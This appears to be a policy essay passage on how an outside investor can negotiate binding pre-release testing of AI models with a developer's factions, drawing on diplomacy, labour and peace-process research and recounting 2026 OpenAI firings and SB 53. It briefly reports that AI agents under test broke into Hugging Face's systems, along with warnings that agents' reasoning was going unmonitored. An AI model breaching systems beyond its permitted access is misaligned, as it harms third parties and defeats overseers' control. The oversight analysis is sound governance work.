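Sebenius's longest case is the American effort to win Soviet consent to a united Germany inside NATO. After the Berlin Wall fell in November 1989, the Soviet Union still had almost 400,000 troops in East Germany and legal rights over the country dating from the Second World War, so it could have blocked unification. Its president, Mikhail Gorbachev, was increasingly willing to agree, but much of the army, the KGB, the Politburo and conservative politicians thought he was conceding far too much.

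President George H. W. Bush and his secretary of state, James Baker, began by not celebrating. Bush told his staff he didn't want to hear gloating, and American journalists criticised him for his lack of emotion. He later told Gorbachev he had tried not to complicate Gorbachev's difficulties, and Gorbachev said he had noticed.

The West had already planned several security, political and economic steps that took account of Soviet interests. Baker's team then presented them together as "nine assurances", which made it easier for Gorbachev to explain at home that the Soviet Union had not simply lost.

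At a White House meeting, Gorbachev accepted that a united Germany could choose its own alliance, which in practice meant NATO. Weeks later, in Berlin, his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, took this back in a harsh statement. Baker answered firmly but did not force the issue. He sent his aide Dennis Ross to ask Sergei Tarasenko, Shevardnadze's assistant, what had happened. Ross learned that the Politburo had prepared the statement and that Shevardnadze could not change it until after the Communist Party congress.

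Bush and Baker therefore tried to strengthen the reformers before the congress ended. For NATO's summit in London, they drafted a 22-paragraph declaration that presented the alliance as more political and less military. Bush sent it to the other leaders only days before the summit, and only leaders and foreign ministers could negotiate it, because Baker feared NATO's officials would weaken it. Baker also sent Shevardnadze a draft in advance. According to Robert Zoellick, another of Baker's aides, Shevardnadze used it to pre-empt opponents such as Marshal Akhromeyev. Shevardnadze later told Baker that the decisions on Germany would have been very difficult without the declaration.

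This account relies heavily on the recollections of Baker and his aides, who had reason to think well of their own diplomacy. It shows fairly convincingly how Shevardnadze used American help, but not how much that help changed the result. Ross says the Americans also made clear that trying to prevent unification would be futile, and West Germany promised the Soviet Union billions of marks. Sebenius leaves the question of when such methods work to further research.

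Arguments meant to win internal support can also cause trouble if they claim more than the agreement contains. In February 1990 Baker had spoken of NATO not moving "one inch" eastward. The final treaty restricted foreign troops in eastern Germany but included no commitments about other countries, and Russian leaders have accused the West of bad faith ever since. If the head of product tells his staff that testing will never take more than four weeks, the agreement should include that limit.

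The Americans helped Gorbachev get past his opponents without winning them over. In August 1991 several of those opponents, including the head of the KGB and the defence minister, tried to overthrow him, but by then the Soviet parliament had ratified the treaty. The investor has a harder task, because a head of product who loses the argument will still set the launch dates next quarter.

### The temptation to mislead one side

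Much of the thinking about negotiation within each side comes from labour relations. Robert McKersie wanted to know how the United Automobile Workers union chose its positions in talks with the manufacturer International Harvester. As Walsh recounts in *A classic negotiation framework, still applicable after 50 years*, the union's Seymour Kahan kept him out of its internal meetings but agreed to brief him after each one. McKersie also interviewed a representative of the manufacturer. In *A Behavioral Theory of Labor Negotiations* (1965), he and Richard Walton called negotiation within a side "intraorganizational bargaining". *From the Negotiating Arena to Conflict Management* (Lipsky, Seeber and Avgar, 2015) quotes their observation that organisations "usually lack internal consensus about the objectives they will attempt to obtain". Members may also disagree about the least they would accept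 and how friendly to be with the other side.

Walton and McKersie distinguish factional conflicts, in which members of one side disagree with each other, from boundary conflicts, in which the negotiator is caught between his own side and the other. A negotiator in a boundary conflict may be tempted to tell each side what it wants to hear.

Sometimes the two negotiators cooperate to deceive other people. A labour negotiator told Sebenius about talks in which both sides knew from the start which terms were feasible. A quick deal would have made union members suspect a sellout, so the negotiators shut themselves in a room from mid-afternoon until the early hours. They ate, drank and swapped stories, occasionally shouting and pounding the table for the people outside. Sebenius also describes how Dominick Misino, a New York police negotiator, persuaded an armed man to surrender by offering to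 make it look as if the police had used force. The man gave up his gun quietly, then screamed and struggled in front of the crowd.

Unlike the crowd, people inside a developer have to carry out what was agreed. A chief executive might assure the investor that the product division supports the tests, and tell the head of product that they are a formality. The disagreement would then come out at the first launch, after the investor had paid. Sebenius warns that sending contradictory messages to different audiences often fails now that statements spread so quickly. The investor can make such messages even harder to sustain by meeting the head of product and having everyone approve the same text. It should also refuse to stage a show for the board, since directors who learn that they approved something on a false account have good reason to repeal it.

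### The second draft

The investor's redraft has four clauses.

1. Testing takes at most 28 days, starting when the evaluator has working access to the model that the company intends to release. Days without access don't count. The directors and the investor receive the evaluator's report at least three days before the period ends, and the company won't release the model until it does.
2. The evaluator brings its own staff and uses computing power that the investor pays for, reserved in a separate account inside the company's secure systems.
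3. The agreement takes effect, and the first payment falls due, once the board, the chief executive, the head of research and the head of product have approved the full text in writing. Without all four approvals, it lapses after 45 days.
4. The investor pays the premium in five stages. A third of each payment goes into a launch budget that the head of product controls. The company can change or end the testing only by a recorded board vote with 60 days' notice, and the remaining payments then stop.

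The maximum duration mainly prevents non-approval, because the head of product can now give customers a date. The rule about days without access guards against non-performance, since the company could otherwise let the 28 days run out before the evaluator saw anything.

Giving the evaluator its own staff and computing power also prevents non-performance. It won't have to request chips from managers who have other uses for them, as Superalignment did. The head of research also loses much less by approving these terms. The company's engineers still have to set up the evaluator's access, so the agreement should name which ones will do it.

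If payment depends on written approval, the investor still has its money if the head of product won't sign. The approvals are also evidence if the company later falls short. But a signatory may leave. Lipsky and colleagues studied a federal agency whose deputy counsel championed mediation and similar ways of settling disputes. Some line managers felt this second-guessed their decisions, and the resulting fight over authority caused her to leave, which weakened the agency's commitment to these methods. The investor could require each signatory's successor to approve the text before the next payment, so that it would learn of any refusal before paying again.

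Staged payment works against both non-performance and repeal. The evaluator, whom the investor pays separately, confirms each step.

| Step | Payment ($ million) | What the company forfeits by stopping before this step |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals signed, separate computing power running | 10 | 100 |
| First release tested | 15 | 90 |
| Second release tested | 20 | 75 |
| Third release tested | 25 | 55 |
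| Fourth release tested | 30 | 30 |

The payments rise because the company has less left to lose as the agreement nears its end. Suppose a test normally costs the company $8 million in delay and staff time, but a rival's launch raises the cost of the fourth test to $24 million. The company would forfeit $30 million by skipping that test, so it still gains by running it. If the investor had instead paid $22.5 million for each of the four tests, the company would have done better to skip the last one.

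The head of product may still block the test when it costs more than usual, because the acceptance rule has to hold for him each time. If $5 million of the usual cost falls on his division, his third of the first test payment just covers it. But if $18 million of the higher cost falls on his division, the $10 million he gets from the last payment does not cover it. The chief executive could overrule him, but may not think the company's gain of only $6 million from the test is worth the fight.

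The notice and recorded vote prevent a quiet rewording like the one that widened OpenAI's 20% promise, because the investor would have a date, a vote and two months to object. A determined board could still repeal the commitment.

### Rewarding people for objecting

The head of product objected and got a launch budget. The head of sales, who also loses money when a launch is late, didn't object and got nothing, so she will probably object next time. If managers can get several million dollars by objecting and lose only a little of the chief executive's goodwill, even those who lose nothing from a late launch have a reason to object. The next outside party will then face more objections, and a smaller share of them will be sincere.

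Managers may invent problems to get compensation, so it is better to offer remedies that are useful only to someone with a real problem. For example, chips that only the evaluator can use are worth nothing to a research head who invented a shortage. When the investor has to pay, it can set the amount by role instead of by who complains, so that the head of sales also gets a share if late launches cost her division money. This makes the agreement more expensive, but she no longer loses out by staying silent. If the investor pays only after each test, a manager who takes the deal and then obstructs it gets little.

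The head of product still has an incentive to exaggerate a loss, though the investor can compare the figures with what earlier delays cost. An investor that expects to make only one such deal may reasonably ignore what the managers learn from it. A regulator that will deal with the same developer every year should be less generous, and may sometimes have to let a deal fail. This also assumes that the objector would accept some version of the testing, and some factions won't.

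Asking someone to sign may give them a veto they didn't have, so the investor should ask only people who could already stop the tests. The chief executive could also state in writing that the head of product no longer schedules the tests, and then the investor wouldn't need his signature.

### When no agreement is better

Accommodating objectors can also leave an agreement with very little in it. The second draft is already much weaker, since the evaluator can no longer hold a release until satisfied. The head of product might next ask for 14 days, then for tests on an earlier version of the model, and then for the report to arrive after the launch, and each request may sound reasonable.

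For each request, the investor can ask whether it reduces the burden of the test, makes the test less likely to find a problem, or both. Separate computing power reduces the burden on the research division without weakening the test. Using an earlier version of the model weakens the test, because the released model may behave differently. A shorter testing period reduces the burden but also weakens the test, so the investor needs someone who understands testing to judge how short it can be.

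The test should at least be able to change a decision about release. The evaluator has to examine the model the company will release, with enough time and access to find a serious fault, and the directors have to get the results while they can still delay the launch. If any of these is missing, the investor should refuse.

A draft that meets this minimum may still not be worth signing. Let V be what the testing is worth to the investor, after its costs, if the company keeps the agreement, and p the chance that it does. Let H be the harm that an announced agreement does by making regulators and other investors relax, and N the value of having no agreement. The investor should sign only if

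p × V − H > N.

With invented values and H = 15:

| Draft | V | p | p × V − H |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, signed over the head of product's objections | 100 | 10% | −5 |
| Second draft | 60 | 70% | 27 |
| Five days of tests on an earlier version | 10 | 95% | −5.5 |

If N is zero, only the second draft is worth signing. The first would be excellent but probably wouldn't be carried out, and the third almost certainly would be but achieves little. If a law requiring proper tests were likely to pass soon, and an agreement would make that less likely, N might be 30, and the investor should then refuse the second draft too.

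The investor's negotiators may not apply this rule, particularly if their employer rewards them for closing deals. An article in MIT Sloan Management Review describes negotiators who accept poor deals because their organisation regards any agreement as better than none, and others who reject good deals that don't match their organisation's stated position. Before the talks, the investor should therefore write down what a test must be able to find, without fixing a number of days, and have someone outside the deal team check the final draft against that requirement.

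## Choosing which factions to deal with

The investor's second draft needs four approvals, but the investor still has to decide whom to talk to before anyone signs. It could deal with the chief executive alone and leave him to manage his colleagues. It could talk to everyone who can stop the tests. Or it could work mainly with people who already want the tests, such as the safety team, and hope they persuade the rest.

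Dealing with the chief executive alone is quickest, and it gives nobody else an opening to ask for money. But the investor hears about the head of product's objections only from the chief executive, who may not know them or may slant them to suit himself. Talking to everyone gives a better picture, but it takes longer and invites the kind of bargaining that won the head of product his launch budget. Supporters of the tests can say which objections are serious, and can argue for the tests in meetings the investor never hears about. But they usually have no veto, and their colleagues may resent them for bringing in an outsider.

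Nobody seems to have compared these approaches across companies. The closest research is on peace talks, where governments and mediators have to decide which parts of a divided movement to deal with.

### Spoilers

Stephen Stedman's *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (1997) defines spoilers as leaders and parties who think a negotiated peace threatens their power, worldview and interests, and who use violence to undermine it. He distinguishes them by their aims. A limited spoiler wants something specific, such as a share of power or safety for its followers. A greedy spoiler asks for more when it has little to lose by asking, and for less when asking is risky. A total spoiler wants complete power and won't accept any compromise.

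Stedman argues that mediators should match their response to the type of faction they face. In Mozambique, United Nations money helped the rebel movement RENAMO become a political party. Its leader announced a boycott just before the 1994 election but soon gave it up. In Cambodia, the Khmer Rouge refused to disarm, and the United Nations held the 1993 election without it, a strategy Stedman calls the "departing train". In Angola, mediators kept offering inducements to Jonas Savimbi, who had gone back to war after losing the 1992 election.

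Rwanda is the closest example of a cut-off that puts pressure on the wrong faction. In early 1994 the United Nations threatened to withdraw its peacekeepers unless the parties carried out their peace agreement. The threat alarmed the people who wanted peace, but not the extremists, who wanted the peacekeepers gone.

Stedman has only a handful of cases, and it is much easier to classify a spoiler afterwards, but the distinction is still useful. A head of product who wants a date he can give to customers has a limited aim, and the investor can meet it. If he asks for something new each time the investor agrees, another concession will probably bring another request. An executive who thinks outsiders shouldn't test models won't accept any version of the commitment, so either the chief executive must overrule him or the investor must give up.

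### How sabotage destroys trust in moderates

*Sabotaging the Peace* (Andrew Kydd and Barbara Walter, 2002) asks why small groups of extremists can wreck agreements that most people on both sides want. It cites figures for 14 peace agreements signed in civil wars between 1988 and 1998. Only 25% of the agreements took effect when there was violence during the talks, compared with 60% when there was none. One or two different outcomes would change those percentages a lot, and violence may be more common when talks are already failing.

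In Kydd and Walter's model, a government considers a deal with moderate leaders but doesn't know whether they are trustworthy. Trustworthy moderates try to stop extremists from attacking, and untrustworthy ones make little effort. The government sees only whether an attack happens, then decides whether to go on with the deal. An attack lowers its trust, especially if the moderates seem strong, because strong leaders who wanted to prevent the attack would probably have succeeded. If everyone knows that the moderates are weak, the government learns little about their intentions from an attack. Kydd and Walter apply the model to the Israeli-Palestinian peace process, in which Hamas carried out a series of bombings a few months before Shimon Peres narrowly lost the 1996 election.

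Inside a company, the equivalent of an attack might be that the evaluator's access stops working in the week before a launch. Suppose the investor thinks there is a 60% chance that the chief executive sincerely wants the tests. With invented numbers:

| | Chief executive in firm control | Chief executive with weak control |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a failure if he is sincere | 10% | 50% |
| Chance of a failure if he is not | 60% | 60% |
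| Investor's belief that he is sincere, after a failure | 20% | 56% |

If the investor ends the deal once its belief falls below 50%, it will do so after a single failure with the stronger chief executive but not with the weaker one. A manager who wants to stop the tests therefore gains most from sabotage when outsiders think the chief executive controls everything.

A chief executive who admits early on which parts of the company he has trouble controlling may be sincerely protecting himself, or he may be preparing an excuse for later. The investor would learn more from what he does after a failure, such as whether he restores access within a day or two and extends the test by the time lost.

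### More factions, and concessions to some of them

David Cunningham's *Veto Players and Civil War Duration* (2006) uses monthly data on the parties to every civil war begun since the Second World War. He counts as veto players the groups that could keep a war going by themselves, and finds a strong correlation between their number and how long wars last. He argues that having more veto players leaves fewer agreements acceptable to everyone, as in Tsebelis's theory, and makes it harder to know what each group would settle for. He adds that alliances shift and that each group has a reason to sign last, when its consent is worth most.

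Long wars also give new groups time to form, which may explain some of the correlation. But leaving out a group that can keep fighting is dangerous. Nineteen parties signed a peace agreement for Burundi in 2000 without the two main rebel groups, and the war continued.

Cunningham's findings are another reason to ask for approval only from people who could already stop the tests. If each person independently has a 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that everyone agrees is 66% with four people and 43% with eight. The investor can still consult people whose approval it doesn't require.

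In *Divide and Conquer or Divide and Concede* (2011), Kathleen Gallagher Cunningham studied the concessions governments made from 1960 into the 2000s to movements seeking autonomy or independence. She found that governments conceded more often to divided movements than to united ones, but that concessions to united movements were more likely to settle the dispute. A government can strengthen a divided movement's moderates by giving them something to show for their moderation, but the other factions keep their demands. Governments choose when to concede, so the disputes in which they conceded to divided movements probably differed in other ways from those in which they conceded to united ones.

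An outside party could collect agreements with a developer's safety team for years without getting a binding test before release. Joint research projects and shared sets of tests would be easy to agree on and would please both sides. The head of product wouldn't object, because none of this would affect a launch.

### What changes when the leader can dismiss people

Armed factions in a civil war have their own weapons, money and territory, so they can usually survive being left out of a deal. A company's head of product controls launch dates only as long as the chief executive keeps them in the job. A deal with the leader alone is therefore less risky in a company than in a civil war, provided the leader is willing to use their authority against people who object. The leader may be unwilling, because some managers are hard to replace and because enough of the staff acting together can reverse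 a dismissal, as OpenAI's directors discovered in November 2023.

The chief executive can also dismiss people who support the commitment, often more easily than those who oppose it. A safety researcher rarely controls a product or a large budget, so removing one harms the company less in the short run. Employees also owe their employer confidentiality. An opposition politician can normally meet a foreign diplomat, but a researcher who discusses a confidential document with an outside evaluator gives the company a reason to fire him, whether or not it is the real reason.

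The investor should therefore use all three approaches, for different purposes. It needs to get a decision from the chief executive, settle the terms with the people who could stop the tests, and use the supporters mainly for information. It shouldn't count on supporters to win the argument unless it has reason to think that others in the company are open to persuasion.

### Support that pressure can bring out

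Leonard Schoppa's *Two-Level Games and Bargaining Outcomes* (1993) suggests how to judge which factions to deal with. He examines the Structural Impediments Initiative, talks in 1989 and 1990 in which the United States pressed Japan to change several parts of its economy. The same American negotiators, backed by the same threat of trade sanctions, did much better on some issues than on others, so the balance of power between the countries can't explain the difference.

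Japan agreed to spend 430 trillion yen on public investment over ten years. It also loosened a law that had let small shopkeepers delay the opening of large stores for years. It conceded far less on the *keiretsu*, groups of companies that own shares in one another and tend to buy from one another.

Schoppa explains this partly by who took part in each decision. Shopkeepers and their allies had dominated policy on large stores. American pressure made it a national issue, which brought in consumers and large retailers who had wanted change but had little say, a process he calls participation expansion. Pressure also worked when the Americans offered a solution to a problem Japanese officials already recognised, which he calls alternative specification. Many officials already thought the distribution system was inefficient, but few people with influence thought the *keiretsu* were a problem,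 and the companies and ministries concerned defended them.

Schoppa's comparison covers a few issues from one set of talks, and he judged how much hidden support each demand had after he knew its outcome. But because the issues shared the same negotiators and threats, the comparison is more convincing than one between unrelated disputes. It also goes further than Putnam's account of Bonn, where the supporters of each measure were already powerful, because the supporters in Schoppa's cases had not been taking part in the decisions.

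For the investor, this means looking for people who would gain from the tests but have no part in release decisions. Sales staff whose large customers keep asking for independent results might be one such group. The investor could ask that they attend the meeting where the company sets its launch plan. It could also present the tests as a way to fix something managers already complain about, such as customers taking months to approve a new model. If nobody inside would benefit and nobody sees a problem, pressure will probably produce little more than a promise.

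### Staff who want more caution

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. One copy of the letter lists 1,171 signatures, and later counts are higher. Korbak, Wang and Balesni report in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that 394 of the signatories worked at OpenAI.

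Senior leaders signed the letter, so it does not divide junior staff from their managers. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists among the signatories Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and chief research officer, Mark Chen. Both companies welcomed the letter, while Meta declined to comment, Gold (2026) reported for CNN in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

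The letter's wording helped it attract so many signatures. Mowshowitz (the blogger thezvi) points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that people could sign if they wanted the option to slow down, even if they thought it was too early to use it. The Decoder quotes a Google employee who signed although he thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good. Signing also didn't commit anyone to giving up a launch date. An outside party seeking four weeks of tests therefore can't assume that 394 people at OpenAI would support it. The senior signatories may be more useful than the total number, because a chief research officer can usually find chips for an evaluator, and someone who has signed such a letter has accepted at least part of the argument.

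Staff became more active in September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly accused the companies of gambling with people's lives. A *New York Times* article, republished by The Irish Times, draws on a dozen employees of four companies. Six people told the reporters that workers were urging top executives to pause development until better safeguards existed. Pamela Mishkin, who used to work at OpenAI, announced a group called the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. It aims to help workers act together to "hold a company to its safety commitments", and she encouraged those who stayed in their jobs to ask how they could use their leverage.

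The executives had reasons to hesitate, since both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public and some people feared that an agreed slowdown would break competition law. Altman nevertheless told employees that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace at the end of that week. Staff pressure may have contributed to both statements, but so may the publicity around Coxon and the security incidents of the summer. The article did not report that any group of employees had refused to work, which would have given them a veto.

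In November Axios reported on a rift inside OpenAI and Anthropic. According to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026), researchers and executives disagreed about how fast to develop AI and whether people could be sure of controlling it. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* adds that insiders were debating whether to restrict future models to internal use, and whether to continue training new ones at all. The staff also disagreed among themselves, as some thought the problems were fixable and others wanted training to stop.

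Axios based its report on more than two dozen sources, but International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* notes that Axios did not name the employees who feared their leaders would put profit before safety. People who talk to reporters about a danger are probably more worried than their average colleague. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if that hurt the company. The Axios report is good evidence that both companies have potential allies, but weak evidence of how many there are or what they could deliver.

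### The dismissals of October 2026

In early October, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The case matters to outside parties because the three had worked closely with independent evaluators, partly on the company's instructions.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, investigate. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI staff disagreed about how much METR should see. According to OpenAI, Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from viewing the company's intellectual property. Korbak says he warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI settled on a limited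 inquiry and put Korbak on the team working with METR.

METR brought in Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, another nonprofit. Korbak says he messaged Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Balesni and Greenblatt were in touch about a different matter. Both wanted AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. Balesni says he got OpenAI's permission to discuss this with Greenblatt and sent him a proposal with the company's secrets removed.

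On 1 September the technology site The Information published an article about the design of OpenAI's new model, Astra. Within weeks OpenAI began investigating the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their phones and found that some of them had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. About a week later the company dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

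All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. In a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally, without details, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes he was really fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says she heard that she was fired for opening an executive's email. By her account, she had asked OpenAI nearly a year earlier to remove her access to that inbox, and she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

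OpenAI says its investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* (Financial Express), its research leaders said the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described, and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The company told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the use of Signal was not approved but was not the only reason for the firings, and that Wang's access to the email was not itself the problem. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI has not published the details.

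The two accounts don't rule each other out. A company can have a sound reason to dismiss someone it also finds inconvenient, and an employee can honestly believe that a message contained no secrets when the company's lawyers think it did. OpenAI may have legal reasons for saying little. Mowshowitz recalls that Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, also says the company used a pretext after he took security concerns to the board. His allegation may make outsiders more suspicious, but it is also disputed and can't establish what happened to these three. Someone independent would have to see the messages, the policies and the investigation's findings to determine that.

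On 8 October the researchers published a letter to the SSC and two other bodies that advise OpenAI on safety and its mission. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to keep supporting open discussion between its researchers and outsiders. They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they said they had coordinated their outside contacts with directors and top executives. A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI would have said so whether or not it agreed, so any rules it writes would be better evidence of its position.

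*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives sent to Altman on 29 October. They asked what information the researchers had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They requested answers by 13 November, but OpenAI does not seem to have published any. They also cited a *New York Times* report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

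The three researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. It did not. METR was one of the four evaluators that signed agreements with the company in November, although NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the evaluators' access as much more restricted than Altman had promised. Any effect on other employees would be harder to see. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise concerns. That is one side's account, but employees could reasonably become more careful even if OpenAI's account is correct, because they don't know exactly what the three did wrong.

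### Safeguards for contact with insiders

An outside party can reduce these risks without knowing who is right about the dismissals. Written rules would have helped whether employees used channels the company had not approved, as OpenAI says, or were dismissed for doing their assigned work with an evaluator, as the researchers say.

**Authorised channels** should be set out in the agreement, which should name the roles that may talk to the evaluator, the subjects they may discuss, the tools they may use and the information they must leave out. Permission to talk isn't enough, since Balesni says he had permission for his conversations with Greenblatt, yet the choice of Signal became an issue. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is a possible model. Its employees should share information except in certain categories, such as model architectures, which the company says have a high risk of leaking.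 Employees who aren't sure whether something is excluded need a named person who will answer quickly and in writing.

The rules also have to cover how the information can be used afterwards. thezvi quotes terms for Apollo Research, another of OpenAI's four evaluators, under which Apollo can't publish anything from discussions with employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo has independent proof. This protects the company if the evaluator misunderstands a remark. But if an employee describes a problem and the company won't confirm it, the evaluator needs independent proof, so it should also have access to the records that would contain it.

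An evaluator with several contacts at a company is less likely to lose all its sources there at once. Suppose each of three contacts has a 30% chance of leaving or moving within a year. If their departures are independent, the chance of losing all three is under 3%. But colleagues on one team may leave together over the same dispute or investigation. If there is a 10% chance of an event that removes all three, and each contact's total risk is still 30%, the chance of losing them all is about 11%. The evaluator should therefore choose contacts from different teams, including at least one, perhaps in engineering or legal, who isn't known as a supporter of the tests. This also makes the relationship look less like an alliance with one faction.

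**Notice when a contact is removed** lets the outside evaluator react before the next test. The agreement could require the company to report within three working days that a contact has left, changed jobs or lost access, and to name a replacement with the same access. The company shouldn't have to reveal private details, so the chair of its safety committee could examine the reasons and tell the evaluator only whether they were related to the evaluator's work. Giving the evaluator a veto over dismissals would go too far, because it would protect even a contact who had leaked secrets.

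A company that wanted to get round this could leave the contact in place but stop inviting him to meetings. The evaluator would have to notice the change itself and would need some way to respond. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. An evaluator with such a right could report that it had lost its main contacts without disclosing anything they had told it.

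The outside party shouldn't ask a friendly researcher for a document it could request through the agreed channel, or tell the chief executive which employees shared its doubts. If it learns something useful in conversation, it can ask the company for the relevant record and rely on that instead.

### What California's whistleblower law protects

Contracts can't cover everything, and some employees will need to take concerns outside the company. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, protects some whistleblowers. It also requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

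A developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting certain information to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It also may not use a policy or contract to prevent such reports. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. Broadly, a catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

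Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and inform officers and directors at least quarterly. In court, an employee must first show that a protected report contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons without the report. This matters when a company says it dismissed someone for mishandling information, because the company holds the records and now bears much of the burden of proof.

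SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it probably excludes a salesperson who learns of a skipped test or an outside contractor who runs it. It also doesn't cover reports to an independent evaluator, an investor or a journalist. For example, it doesn't protect a safety researcher who tells METR about a problem, though it would protect a qualifying report of the same problem to the attorney general. Other laws may help in some cases, such as California's general protection for employees who report violations of law to the authorities.

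Many broken commitments also fall short of the law's threshold. If the company cuts the investor's 28-day test to ten days, an employee may find it hard to show a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The investor could ask the company to put the test in its published safety framework. A large developer has to comply with its framework, so cutting the test short would then be a violation that covered employees could report to the attorney general.

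The investor can add a contract clause in which the company promises not to punish or sue employees for truthfully answering the evaluator's questions through the agreed channel. The clause should say that employees can enforce it themselves. Otherwise, an employee dismissed for answering would depend on the investor to bring the case, and by then the investor may prefer to stay on good terms with the company.

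## Giving a safety committee the power to stop a release

People inside a developer who want more caution usually can't block anything, so an outside party that relies on them depends on how persuasive they are. An outside party with enough leverage can instead get the developer to give a safety body a veto. The attorneys general of California and Delaware did this in October 2025, when they made the powers of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) a condition of letting the company restructure.

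In Tsebelis's theory, a veto player can only preserve the default, which is whatever happens without its consent. A new veto therefore helps safety only if the default is safe. Another veto favours caution if a model stays unreleased until a committee approves it, but if the product division may launch unless somebody stops it, the committee has to win an argument each time it wants to prevent a release.

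The attorneys general had leverage because they supervise charities, and either could have sued to block the restructuring. A lawsuit would have hurt the investors and executives who wanted it. Unusually, the people who had to accept a safety commitment were mostly those with the most to lose if talks failed.

### What the two states obtained

Under the memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI's nonprofit alone appoints the directors of the public benefit corporation that runs the company's business, and it can remove them. It keeps this power as long as it holds a special class of shares, which only the nonprofit's board can decide to give up.

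Other shareholders can also remove the company's directors. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) explains that this takes two thirds of the votes and that they can remove at most a third of the board in any twelve months. The nonprofit held a 26% stake at the time of the restructuring, so if each share carries one vote, removing a director it supported would have required about 90% of the other votes. Investors could in theory remove directors they found too cautious, but it would be hard.

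On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests. This should help a director who wants to delay a launch but fears a lawsuit over the lost profits. It does less to restrain a director who wants to go ahead, because he can sincerely argue that the mission requires revenue or a lead over less careful rivals. The rule also covers members of the SSC, but not the managers who decide how to run a test.

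The SSC belongs to the nonprofit. The company must sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security, consistent with practice before the restructuring. The nonprofit's board described that practice in a written consent it adopted in September 2024, which OpenAI has not published. The committee can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds.

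The committee's chair must be a director of the nonprofit who does not sit on the company's board. The chair may attend all meetings of that board and its committees, and receives everything the board regularly receives, along with any additional material it gets on safety and security.

The nonprofit can also ask the company for staff, research, models and other resources that it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. So if the SSC lacks staff, the nonprofit may not have asked for any.

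OpenAI must notify California before any material change to the SSC's authority, though the memorandum sets no number of days. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, a cut in its own rights or a new mission for the company. An incomplete notice does not count. The attorney general can hire experts to review the transaction at the nonprofit's expense. He can't forbid the change himself, but he has three weeks to go to court. Neither side can end the memorandum alone.

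Senior people from the company must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's Mission and Strategy Committee twice a year. The clause doesn't mention the SSC, so an attorney general who wants to know how the SSC voted on a model would presumably have to ask separately.

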